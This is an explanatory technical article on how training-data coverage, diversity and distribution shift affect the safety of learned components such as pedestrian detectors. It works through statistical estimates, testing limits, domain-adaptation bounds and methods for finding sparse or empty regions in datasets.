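# How training-data diversity and input coverage affect the safety of machine-learning components

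## Learned components, their inputs and changes in the data

A learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Cars use learned components to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to mark suspect regions in scans. Training adjusts the component until its outputs closely match a finite set of examples. In service, it receives inputs that nobody collected in advance, and its errors on those inputs can injure people. Research on data coverage tries to establish how much of the range of possible inputs the examples cover, and whether that coverage affects safety.

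Many detectors that report whether a camera image contains a pedestrian were first trained mostly on images of dry roads in daylight. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) noted that three common datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and the Caltech pedestrian set, all came from daylight drives under clear skies. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes still dominate the large driving datasets. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, with no further training, on fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. At night the score fell by up to 62.90% of its clear-weather value. The clear and the adverse images came from two separate collections,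 so differences in camera, place or labelling may account for part of the fall.

### Training data as a specification

Engineers normally write down what a program should do and then check the program against that specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) uses pedestrian detection to show where this method fails. The detector takes an array of pixels and outputs yes or no. One possible rule requires two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright. Almost anything that satisfies this rule is a pedestrian, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair. Another rule, "less than eight feet tall", includes practically every pedestrian, along with most other objects on a street. Nobody has a rule that includes all pedestrians and nothing else, and terms such as "leg" and "head" are no easier to define in pixels than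 "pedestrian".

Developers therefore supply examples, each pairing an image with its correct answer, or label. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for showing that learned components are safe, that the data "encode the requirements". Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification, because it fixes the answer only for the examples it contains, whereas a specification constrains an unlimited number of inputs. Both descriptions can be right, since the data serve as an incomplete specification.

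The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats gaps in training data as permanent, since nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. According to the report, safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between training examples should produce an output between theirs. This is plausible for a pedestrian in a grey coat when the data include black and white coats. The assumption gives little reason to expect a correct output for a street at night when all the examples show daylight.

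### Inputs and operating conditions

A sample is one example, here one image with its label. A feature is one measurable property of an input, such as brightness, rainfall or the distance to the nearest person. The input space is the set of all combinations of values that the component's inputs could take.

The operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, is narrower. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term to the learned component itself and asks for the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters. An ODD for the pedestrian detector might include light from full sun down to street lamps, rain up to a stated intensity, and speeds up to 60 km/h, or 40 km/h in heavy rain.

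Ashmore and colleagues separate four regions of input:

- The *input domain* holds everything that the software can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, that is 256 to the power 65,536 images, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise.
- The *operational domain* holds the inputs to expect in the intended use, a tiny part of the input domain. For the detector these are images of real streets, including images with a fly on the lens.
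- The *failure domain* holds inputs that arise when another part of the system has failed. A cracked lens belongs here, because the crack is a state of the system and the fly is an effect of the environment.
- The *adversarial domain* holds inputs from an attacker, among them images with small alterations chosen to make the detector give the wrong answer.

Each region calls for a different kind of search. Knowledge of roads and weather helps developers find operational inputs. For the failure domain, engineers examine the system's architecture for faults that could reach the detector. If the car discards images from a camera that fails its self-test, the training data doesn't need to include them. Developers can look for adversarial inputs by trying known attacks, but this leaves unknown attacks uncovered. Because the searches differ, a dataset can cover street scenes thoroughly and still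 have no images taken through a cracked lens.

A component can also fail inside its ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, compare the ODD with the region that a component has learned, using the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the component may fail to learn from a handful of images. It may also fail on a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. More data would help with the rare signs but might not fix failures caused by those settings.

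An input that is outside the ODD is not the same as one that is out-of-distribution. EASA calls an input an outlier if it falls outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. For the detector, an image taken at 90 km/h is an outlier, while a night image is within the ODD but out-of-distribution. EASA uses a third category, novelty, for inputs that fall within every stated range only because the developers left out a parameter. For example, an image of a smoke-filled street can pass every range check if the developers didn't consider smoke.

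### Coverage, completeness, representativeness and diversity

Coverage, completeness, representativeness and diversity are different properties of a dataset. Coverage is how much of a defined input space the data reach, by a stated measure. A dataset is complete if it includes every relevant region or combination of conditions, and representative if conditions appear in the proportions expected in operation. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another, again by a stated measure.

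The invented datasets below show how a dataset can have one of these properties without another. Each has 1,000 images and two features, light and road surface. The bins, which are the intervals or categories used for counting, are day and night for light, and dry and wet for road surface. The last column gives the Shannon entropy of the image counts for the four combinations, −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of images in combination i. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists it among the measures of diversity.

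| Dataset | Dry day | Wet day | Dry night | Wet night | Single bins reached | Combinations reached | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in operation | 700 | 150 | 120 | 30 | – | – | 1.29 |
| A | 700 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.29 |
| B | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.00 |
| C | 340 | 330 | 330 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.58 |
| D | 970 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.22 |

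Dataset A is complete and representative. B is complete and more diverse than A but unrepresentative, because wet nights appear at more than eight times their expected share. C is also more diverse than A, but it is incomplete because it has no wet nights. D resembles the pedestrian detector's training data. D's coverage is 100% when the bins of each feature are counted separately and 75% when combinations are counted, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted. Dataset size also matters, because a random sample of only 50 images from the expected conditions would contain no wet nights about 22% of the time.

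Entropy is limited too, because it doesn't measure how much the images within a category differ. If all 250 wet-night images in B were successive frames from one street, the score would still be 2 bits. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also describe a geometric measure, which treats each image as a vector of features and measures the volume the vectors span. The vectors of near-identical frames point in nearly the same direction, so they span almost no volume.

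Authors do not agree on what "representative" means. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found it used both for a miniature of the population, as in dataset A, and for a sample that includes the population's full variety, as in dataset B. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at one track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, 66 relied on the idea of variety and 15 on the idea of a miniature. EASA defines representativeness in the miniature sense. The DEEL Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative in that sense without knowing the distribution of the population. For the detector, someone would have to know how often pedestrians cross wet roads at night.

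### Three types of distribution shift

Even a dataset that matches today's roads can stop matching them. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, and P(x, y) for the probability of the two occurring together. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, sorts shifts by the factor that changes in

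P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A person in the road is still a pedestrian after dark, so the correct answers are unchanged, but dark images have become common. They also list other causes, including a camera mounting that works loose and vibrates, more fog than the designers anticipated, and importing a car designed for US roads into the United Kingdom.

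In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, 10% of the training images might contain a pedestrian, but the car might then drive down a shopping street where 40% of images do. Pedestrians look the same as before, but an ambiguous image is now more likely to contain one. If a blurred shape is nine times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when none is, Bayes' rule gives a 50% probability of a pedestrian under the training proportions and about 86% on the shopping street. A detector that still assumes the training proportions will therefore underestimate the probability of a pedestrian there.

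In concept shift, P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same. Ashmore and colleagues mention a person walking astride a bicycle, whom one annotator might label a pedestrian and another a cyclist. If the developers trained with the label "cyclist" and the car maker later decides that such people count as pedestrians, the correct label changes for the same images. More images with the old labels would only reinforce the error. According to the knowledge-tracing study, this is perhaps the hardest type of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what such a component is meant to estimate.

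Real changes often mix the types. Nightfall alters the images and may also alter how many of them contain pedestrians.

Much of machine-learning theory assumes that the training data and all later inputs come from one fixed distribution. If so, a good result on held-back test data is a fair forecast of performance in use. The National Academies conclude that algorithms built on this assumption break down when the distribution changes, which they regard as inevitable in real applications. They give three causes of the mismatch. First, the data may cover part of the ODD poorly. Second, developers may have trained on simulated scenes, often because the real ones are rare and dangerous, and the simulation differs from reality. Third, rare cases may become common. Training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on frequent ones, so a model for reading scans from a university hospital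 can do worse at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

As an invented example of the last of these, suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night. If 5% of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses 2.9% overall. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the same detector misses 9.2%.

A strict ODD gives only partial protection. New kinds of vehicle can appear inside it. A car that must stay out of fog also has to recognise fog, perhaps with another learned component that makes errors too.

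### Average accuracy and risk

The overall miss rate gives every miss the same weight. If p is the share of encounters that occur in a given scenario and e is the miss rate in that scenario, the overall miss rate is the sum of p × e over all scenarios. Risk is the sum of p × e × h, where h is the harm that a miss in that scenario is likely to cause.

The pedestrian detector described earlier has 5% of its encounters at night, and its accuracy, the share of pedestrians it finds, is 97.1%. If a miss at night does ten times the harm of a miss by day, because the human driver is also less likely to see the pedestrian in time, night carries 84% of the risk. Halving the daytime miss rate would raise accuracy to about 98.1% and cut risk by 8%. Halving the night-time miss rate would raise accuracy only to 97.6% but cut risk by 42%, so a team that chose between the two improvements by average accuracy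 would pick the less safe one.

A pedestrian detector's average error rate can hide differences between groups of people and between lighting conditions. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The average difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned people was 0.44%, but it was 0.15% in daylight and 3.16% at night. These results do not establish that the training data caused the differences.

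Ordinary training has the same weakness as the average score, since it minimises the mean error over the whole training set. Representative data do not fix this. Salay and Czarnecki observe that safety-critical cases are often rare, so a dataset that mirrors real driving contains few of them. They recommend weighting coverage by risk, with more data where errors would do more harm, which would make dataset A somewhat more like B.

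The National Academies propose to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an error target for each based on the potential harm, and collect data until the component meets each target. Because scenario frequencies can change, they want risk to stay below a set tolerance across a range of frequencies. However, a single component built to handle every mix of scenarios may be so conservative that it performs poorly, like a car that brakes for every shadow. The approach also assumes that the training data vary in every way that new situations will differ, which developers cannot check before deployment.

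## What mathematics says about unseen inputs

A dataset would need an example of every combination of conditions to cover all the ways new situations might differ. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of features that full coverage is usually impossible.

### Growth in the number of combinations

If each of d features has k bins, the input space has k^d cells, one for each combination of bins. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector track ten features, such as light, rain, speed and distance to the nearest person, with five bins each. That makes 5^10 = 9,765,625 cells. A million images can cover at most 10.2% of them, even if no two images share a cell. With twenty features there are about 95 trillion cells, and a million images cover at most one in 95 million.

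Random collection needs many more images than there are cells, because the last empty cells take a long time to fill by chance. If all 9.8 million cells were equally likely, developers would need about 163 million images on average to reach every one. Real conditions are far from equally likely, so the true figure would be higher. Developers can strike out impossible cells, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, but striking out 99% of the twenty-feature cells would still leave nearly a trillion.

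### The chance of meeting an unseen type of input

Empty cells matter less if inputs hardly ever fall in them. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next input belongs to a type missing from the data:

P(next input is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs in the sample and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If one input is removed from the sample at random, its type is missing from the remaining inputs only if it was the sole example, which has probability N₁/n. The removed input stands in for the next one to arrive, so N₁/n estimates the probability that the next input will be of a type not yet seen.

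Suppose 100,000 images occupy 20,000 of the 9.8 million cells, and 4,000 of those cells hold a single image. Coverage is only 0.2%, but the estimated chance that the next image falls in an empty cell is 4,000/100,000, or 4%. Coverage can therefore be very low even when the chance of an unseen combination is fairly low. Even so, if a detector has 1,000 encounters a day, about 40 of them would involve unseen combinations.

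The estimate assumes that the images are independent draws from the distribution the component will meet in use. Frames from the same video scene are not independent. If every scene contributes ten near-identical frames, hardly any cell holds just one image, and the estimate drops towards zero even though the data are no more varied. Developers can avoid this by counting scenes instead of frames. They have no similar fix for a change in the distribution. An estimate from summer images gives the chance of a new combination on another summer day, but the chance in January may be much higher.

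### Failure-free testing

Testers can ignore the cells and simply count failures. If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, after n clean trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

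Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, the probability of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The number of death-free miles needed to show with confidence C = 0.95 that a car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

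n = ln(1 − C) / ln R = (−2.996) / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The requirement for injuries is only about 3.9 million injury-free miles, because injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough with respect to deaths and injuries. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven close to 275 million miles, but in public service rather than in testing before release.

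*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million figure comes from the exact formula, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, since the normal approximation works well with 96 expected deaths.

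The December 2025 mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a more basic criticism. Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage, but nobody would build one without taking precautions that give some confidence beforehand. The post discusses how much failure-free driving adds to that confidence. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and give the other 10% to a rate of 5. After 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 1.2%. If they had started at even odds, it would still be 9.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting confidence, which needs evidence of its own.

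Engineers have often set far stricter targets for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

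They also examined whether testers could save time by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In data from one real program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the demonstration would take about 16 months. This exception doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, which processes many images every second.

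Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

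All these calculations assume a constant failure probability, and Butler and Finelli note that a varying one would require even more testing. A learned component's failure probability varies with the mix of its inputs. If the pedestrian detector handles 3,000 encounters without a miss, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if only 5% of those encounters, or 150, happened at night, we can only conclude with the same confidence that its night-time miss rate is below 2%.

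### Estimating errors after the inputs change

When developers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can sometimes correct for it without new labels. Under covariate shift the error rate e(x) on a given input x stays the same, so the average error in use is

Σ p_use(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × e(x).

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. Developers multiply each example's error by its weight to predict performance or to train a component for the new conditions.

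For the detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, night makes up 5% of the data but 40% of winter driving. Night images therefore get a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and day images a weight of 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. The weighted miss rate is 0.95 × 0.63 × 2% + 0.05 × 8 × 20% = 9.2%, the correct figure for winter. However, the estimate now depends mostly on a few night images. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 images weighted this way are worth about 279 unweighted ones.

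Importance weighting fails where p_train(x) is zero. Dataset C has no wet nights, so there are no examples to weight and the ratio is undefined. If wet nights make up 3% of driving, the data are compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100% on them. The overall miss rate is then uncertain by three percentage points, and the risk is much more uncertain than that if misses on wet nights do the most harm.

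Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not need the correct answers to stay the same. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. Let H be the set of rules that training can choose from, and h the rule it chose. Leaving aside an allowance for finite samples, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

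- *ε_T(h)* is the error rate in the target conditions, which developers want to know.
- *ε_S(h)* is the error rate in the source conditions. Developers can estimate it from held-back labelled data.
- *d_HΔH(S, T)* measures how different the inputs look to rules of this kind. Take any two rules in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, and estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs. In practice developers can approximate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it can't, the divergence is small.
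- *λ* is the lowest combined error, on source and target together, that any single rule in H can achieve. Nobody can measure it without labels from the target.

The term λ covers changes in the correct answers. Suppose 2% of images show people on bicycles, whom the car maker relabelled as pedestrians. The images themselves haven't changed, so the divergence is zero. But any single rule now gets these images wrong under either the old labels or the new ones, so λ is at least 0.02. Unlabelled images alone are not enough to detect this change in the labels.

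The bound is also loose. For m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the allowance for finite samples is 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules in H are, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d = 1,000, a million inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, this allowance adds 0.68 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1, and large neural networks have a far higher d. The divergence can also be large for harmless reasons, for example when a new camera gives every image a slight tint that a classifier can pick up but that doesn't affect the detector. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what developers would have to know than for predicting a miss rate.

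A few labelled target examples help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training that weights target errors by α and source errors by 1 − α. As α rises, the part of their bound that depends on the divergence and λ shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, but training relies more on a small sample.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

Engineers often trust a model when it interpolates between known cases and distrust it when it extrapolates. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines this distinction by the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new input inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation.

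When inputs have many dimensions, almost every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero if the dataset has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, and to one if it has more. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and a number with 9,860 digits for a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels.

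*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius. So new points land near the edge, where the hull of a finite sample doesn't reach.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed three image collections through ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers it computes for each image. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

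| Collection | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks correctly classify many images outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues argue that being outside it does not indicate poor performance. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, even with 64 features, but that their distance from it is limited.

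In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16, using a second network that learned to reconstruct them. Four or eight were enough to preserve classification accuracy on digits and small photographs, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. He found that accuracy was more strongly related to closeness to training examples than to being inside the hull.

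The two results are compatible because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. If the data lie on a curve through many dimensions, a network can learn the one number that varies along it. In that coordinate the curve is a straight line, and any point between two training points lies inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had used the corners of a many-dimensional cube to show that such compression can mislead. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but none of eight popular methods for plotting the corners in two dimensions preserved this property.

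Hull membership fails as a safety criterion because it can be too strict or too lenient. A test on pixels would reject nearly every image, including those the detector handles well, while a test on a few features can accept conditions that nobody has recorded. For example, if the training data contain only dry nights and days of heavy rain, moderate rain at dusk is in the hull, although the nearest example may be very different.

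### Extra data for robustness to small changes

An attacker can look for errors very close to the training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many training examples a component needs to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to its inputs. In their model, each input has d features, and the two classes have average values θ and −θ, with entries of about 1 in size. Every feature also has random noise of size d^(1/4). The noise on any single feature is larger than the signal, but the signal adds up across features, so a rule learned from one example can be 99% accurate.

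An attacker may now change every feature by up to ε. The rule gives each feature a weight, and with a single example these weights are mostly noise, of size about d^(1/4). The attacker can shift the total by about ε × d × d^(1/4), or ε × d^(5/4), while the signal contributes only about d, so the attack succeeds for large d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which reduces the shift to about ε × d^(5/4)/√n. The signal exceeds this shift only when n is at least about ε²√d.

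Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an error rate close to 50% under attack. In this model, going from CIFAR images, with 3,072 values each, to ImageNet images, with 150,528, would multiply the number of examples needed by seven. The proof uses only one fixed alteration per class, so the result also holds if the inputs happen to shift in that way without an attacker.

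The number of extra training examples a component needs to resist attacks depends on the type of data. When every feature is either −1 or +1, the component can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two, so one training example is still enough. This may explain why networks resist attacks well on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On MNIST, a network that Schmidt and colleagues trained to resist attacks reached about 90% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, another such network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images.

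Later research qualified the idea that more data will close the gap between robust models and ordinary ones. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen it. The paper itself analyzes the accuracy of robust models on unaltered inputs and finds that additional data can improve it, reduce it, or do one and then the other.

### Diversity and the choice of rule

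Variety in the training data can also change which rule a component learns. The clearest theory concerns in-context learning, the ability of transformers to learn a task from examples in the input without any change to the network. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer trained on sequences of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Each task was one set of eight weights, and the network had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like a procedure that compares the earlier pairs with the sets of weights seen in training and averages the sets that fit. This worked very well on the training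 tasks and badly on new ones. With many more training tasks, the network's behavior approached ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weights.

The network needed between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks before more sequences from the same tasks made it better at new ones. Below that threshold, more sequences made it worse at new tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, whereas the number of cells in a grid would be squared. The network had learned a general method, so it did not need examples throughout the space. But the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test the network on a different kind of task.

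Low diversity in training data can favour a shortcut, as Kawata, Song and colleagues showed in December 2025 in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. They studied sequences in which a trigger symbol appears twice, and the network must copy the symbol that followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler symbols before the first trigger always equalled the number between the copied symbol and the second trigger. With three fillers in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can learn a general rule, "find the earlier trigger and copy what comes next", or a positional one, "at position 9, copy position 5". Both rules get every training sequence right and would pass any held-back test with the same spacing, but only the general rule works when the two gaps differ.

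Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of gap lengths decides between them. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ, their measure is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

Training strengthens both rules at once. Each gap length supports its own positional rule, but all support the same general rule. R measures the strongest positional signal relative to the general one. R is 1 if every gap has length 3 and 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally common. The network learns the general rule when R is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to the number of different triggers. Longer gaps also lower R, to 0.20 if lengths 13 to 18 are equally common, but longer sequences take more computation to process.

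The proof covers a network with one layer, after a single large training step on each of its two sets of parameters. Each input also already includes the identity of the preceding symbol, which a network normally needs another layer to provide. In experiments with three-layer networks and ordinary training, more varied gaps again favoured the general rule, but the transition was less sharp.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (June 2026), Kwon, Xu and colleagues asked how far a network can go beyond its training tasks. They again used weighted sums, but drew the training weights from several low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat slices through the space of all possible weights. For example, a network might see tasks that use only the first five of ten weights and tasks that use only the last five, so a task that mixes all ten has zero probability in training.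 They proved that the network still solves the mixed task, with no error beyond the noise, because the task lies in the span of the training slices, meaning that adding and scaling members of those slices can produce it.

The network's error outside the span is predictable. If the new tasks lie at an angle θ to a span of q dimensions, the squared error is q sin²θ plus the noise. With q = 10, an angle of 30 degrees adds 2.5 to the squared error, and an angle of 90 degrees adds 10, as much as if the network had ignored the examples.

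These theorems assume a simplified one-layer transformer with the best possible parameters, normally distributed inputs and very long sequences of examples. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2, a small language-model architecture, some of which used curves built from cosines and polynomials.

The result shows that a component can be correct on inputs where importance weighting has no training examples to reweight, provided that new tasks are combinations of old ones in this exact sense. Wet nights might not meet that condition for the pedestrian detector, because headlights reflected in a wet road can hide a person, and neither dry nights nor wet days contain examples of this.

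## Finding sparse and empty regions in a dataset

The lack of wet nights in dataset C is easy to see because the dataset has only two features with two bins each. Most features are continuous, so somebody has to choose the bin boundaries. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) object that a split by age can make a 35-year-old "young" and a 36-year-old "old". A wide bin can also hide a gap. The alternative is to measure how many samples lie near a given point, or how large the spaces between samples are.

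### Counting neighbours in a box

An axis-aligned box sets a lower and an upper limit for every feature, such as speeds from 20 to 40 km/h and rainfall from 0 to 2 mm an hour. Deciding whether a sample is inside takes at most two comparisons per feature, so the method needs no special hardware. Developers can use such boxes to measure density in five steps:

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 with s = (o − min)/(max − min), where o is the original value and min and max are the smallest and largest values in the data. All samples now lie in a cube with d dimensions, one per feature, and sides of length 1.
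2. Choose the size of the box. If n samples filled the cube evenly, a box with sides of length l would hold about n × l^d of them. A box that should hold x samples therefore has sides of length l = (x/n)^(1/d).
3. Centre a box on each sample and count the samples inside. If part of the box sticks out of the cube, slide it back in first.
4. Divide the 99th percentile of these counts by the 1st, which compares the densest parts of the data with the sparsest.
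5. List every sample whose box holds no other sample. These are the outliers.

The Iris dataset gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers (sepal length and width, petal length and width). As a fraction of each measurement's range, a box that should hold one flower has sides of (1/150)^(1/4) = 0.29. A box that should hold ten has sides of (10/150)^(1/4) = 0.51, so a "neighbourhood" of ten flowers spans about half the range of every measurement. Adding data shrinks the box only slowly. With a million images and ten features, a box for ten images still has sides of 0.32, and with twenty features 0.56.

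As a rule of thumb, a density ratio under 100 is acceptable and one above 1,000 needs special justification. If the sparsest boxes in the pedestrian data held 2 images and the densest 5,000, the ratio would be 2,500. The developers might be able to justify that, for instance if they had deliberately collected more images where errors do more harm. The thresholds come from experience with a few datasets, and nobody has derived them from error rates.

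Outliers are worth checking with a subject expert, because they can be recording errors or can have a disproportionate effect on training. In the Pen Digits data, which describe each handwritten digit by eight pen positions, the sample in the sparsest region might be an oddly written 6 or 8, while the sample in the densest region is an ordinary 2.

Step 1 is a problem for safety work because the cube extends only as far as the recorded values. If a dataset has no night images, the cube has no dark region where the gap could appear. A single faulty speed reading of 600 km/h would instead stretch the range too far, squeezing all real speeds up to 60 km/h into a tenth of it. Developers can avoid both problems by scaling each feature to the limits in the ODD.

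### Searching for large empty regions

To find regions with no samples, which boxes centred on samples miss, developers search for empty hyper-rectangles. These are boxes in any number of dimensions that contain no samples. *Big Holes in Big Data* (Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie, 2017) explains that an exact search is impractical with many features, because the number of empty boxes that can't be enlarged any further can rise in proportion to n^(d−1), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of features. For a million samples with ten features, n^(d−1) is 10^54.

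Their program instead picks a random point in the cube and, for each feature separately, finds the nearest recorded values below and above it. These values form a first box, which is empty because no sample has a value strictly between them. The program then pushes the sides outwards until each meets a sample or the edge of the cube. It repeats this from many random starting points and keeps the largest box.

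A random point is more likely to land in a large hole than a small one. In one experiment, only 14 of 108,509 starting points led to a box with a volume of 1/n or less. The time needed grows with d²n², which is manageable, but the search may miss the largest hole. Expanding one side fully before starting on the next tends to produce long, thin boxes, while expanding all sides together produces more even ones.

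When all sides grow together, the search finds an empty region that fills more than 25% of the cube in both the Iris data and Cover Type, a dataset with ten measurements of each forest plot. The Iris region includes all sepal sizes, scaled petal lengths above 0.15 and scaled petal widths below 0.38, so its volume is 0.85 × 0.38, or about 32% of the cube. None of the 150 flowers has petals both longer than about 1.9 cm and narrower than about 1.0 cm.

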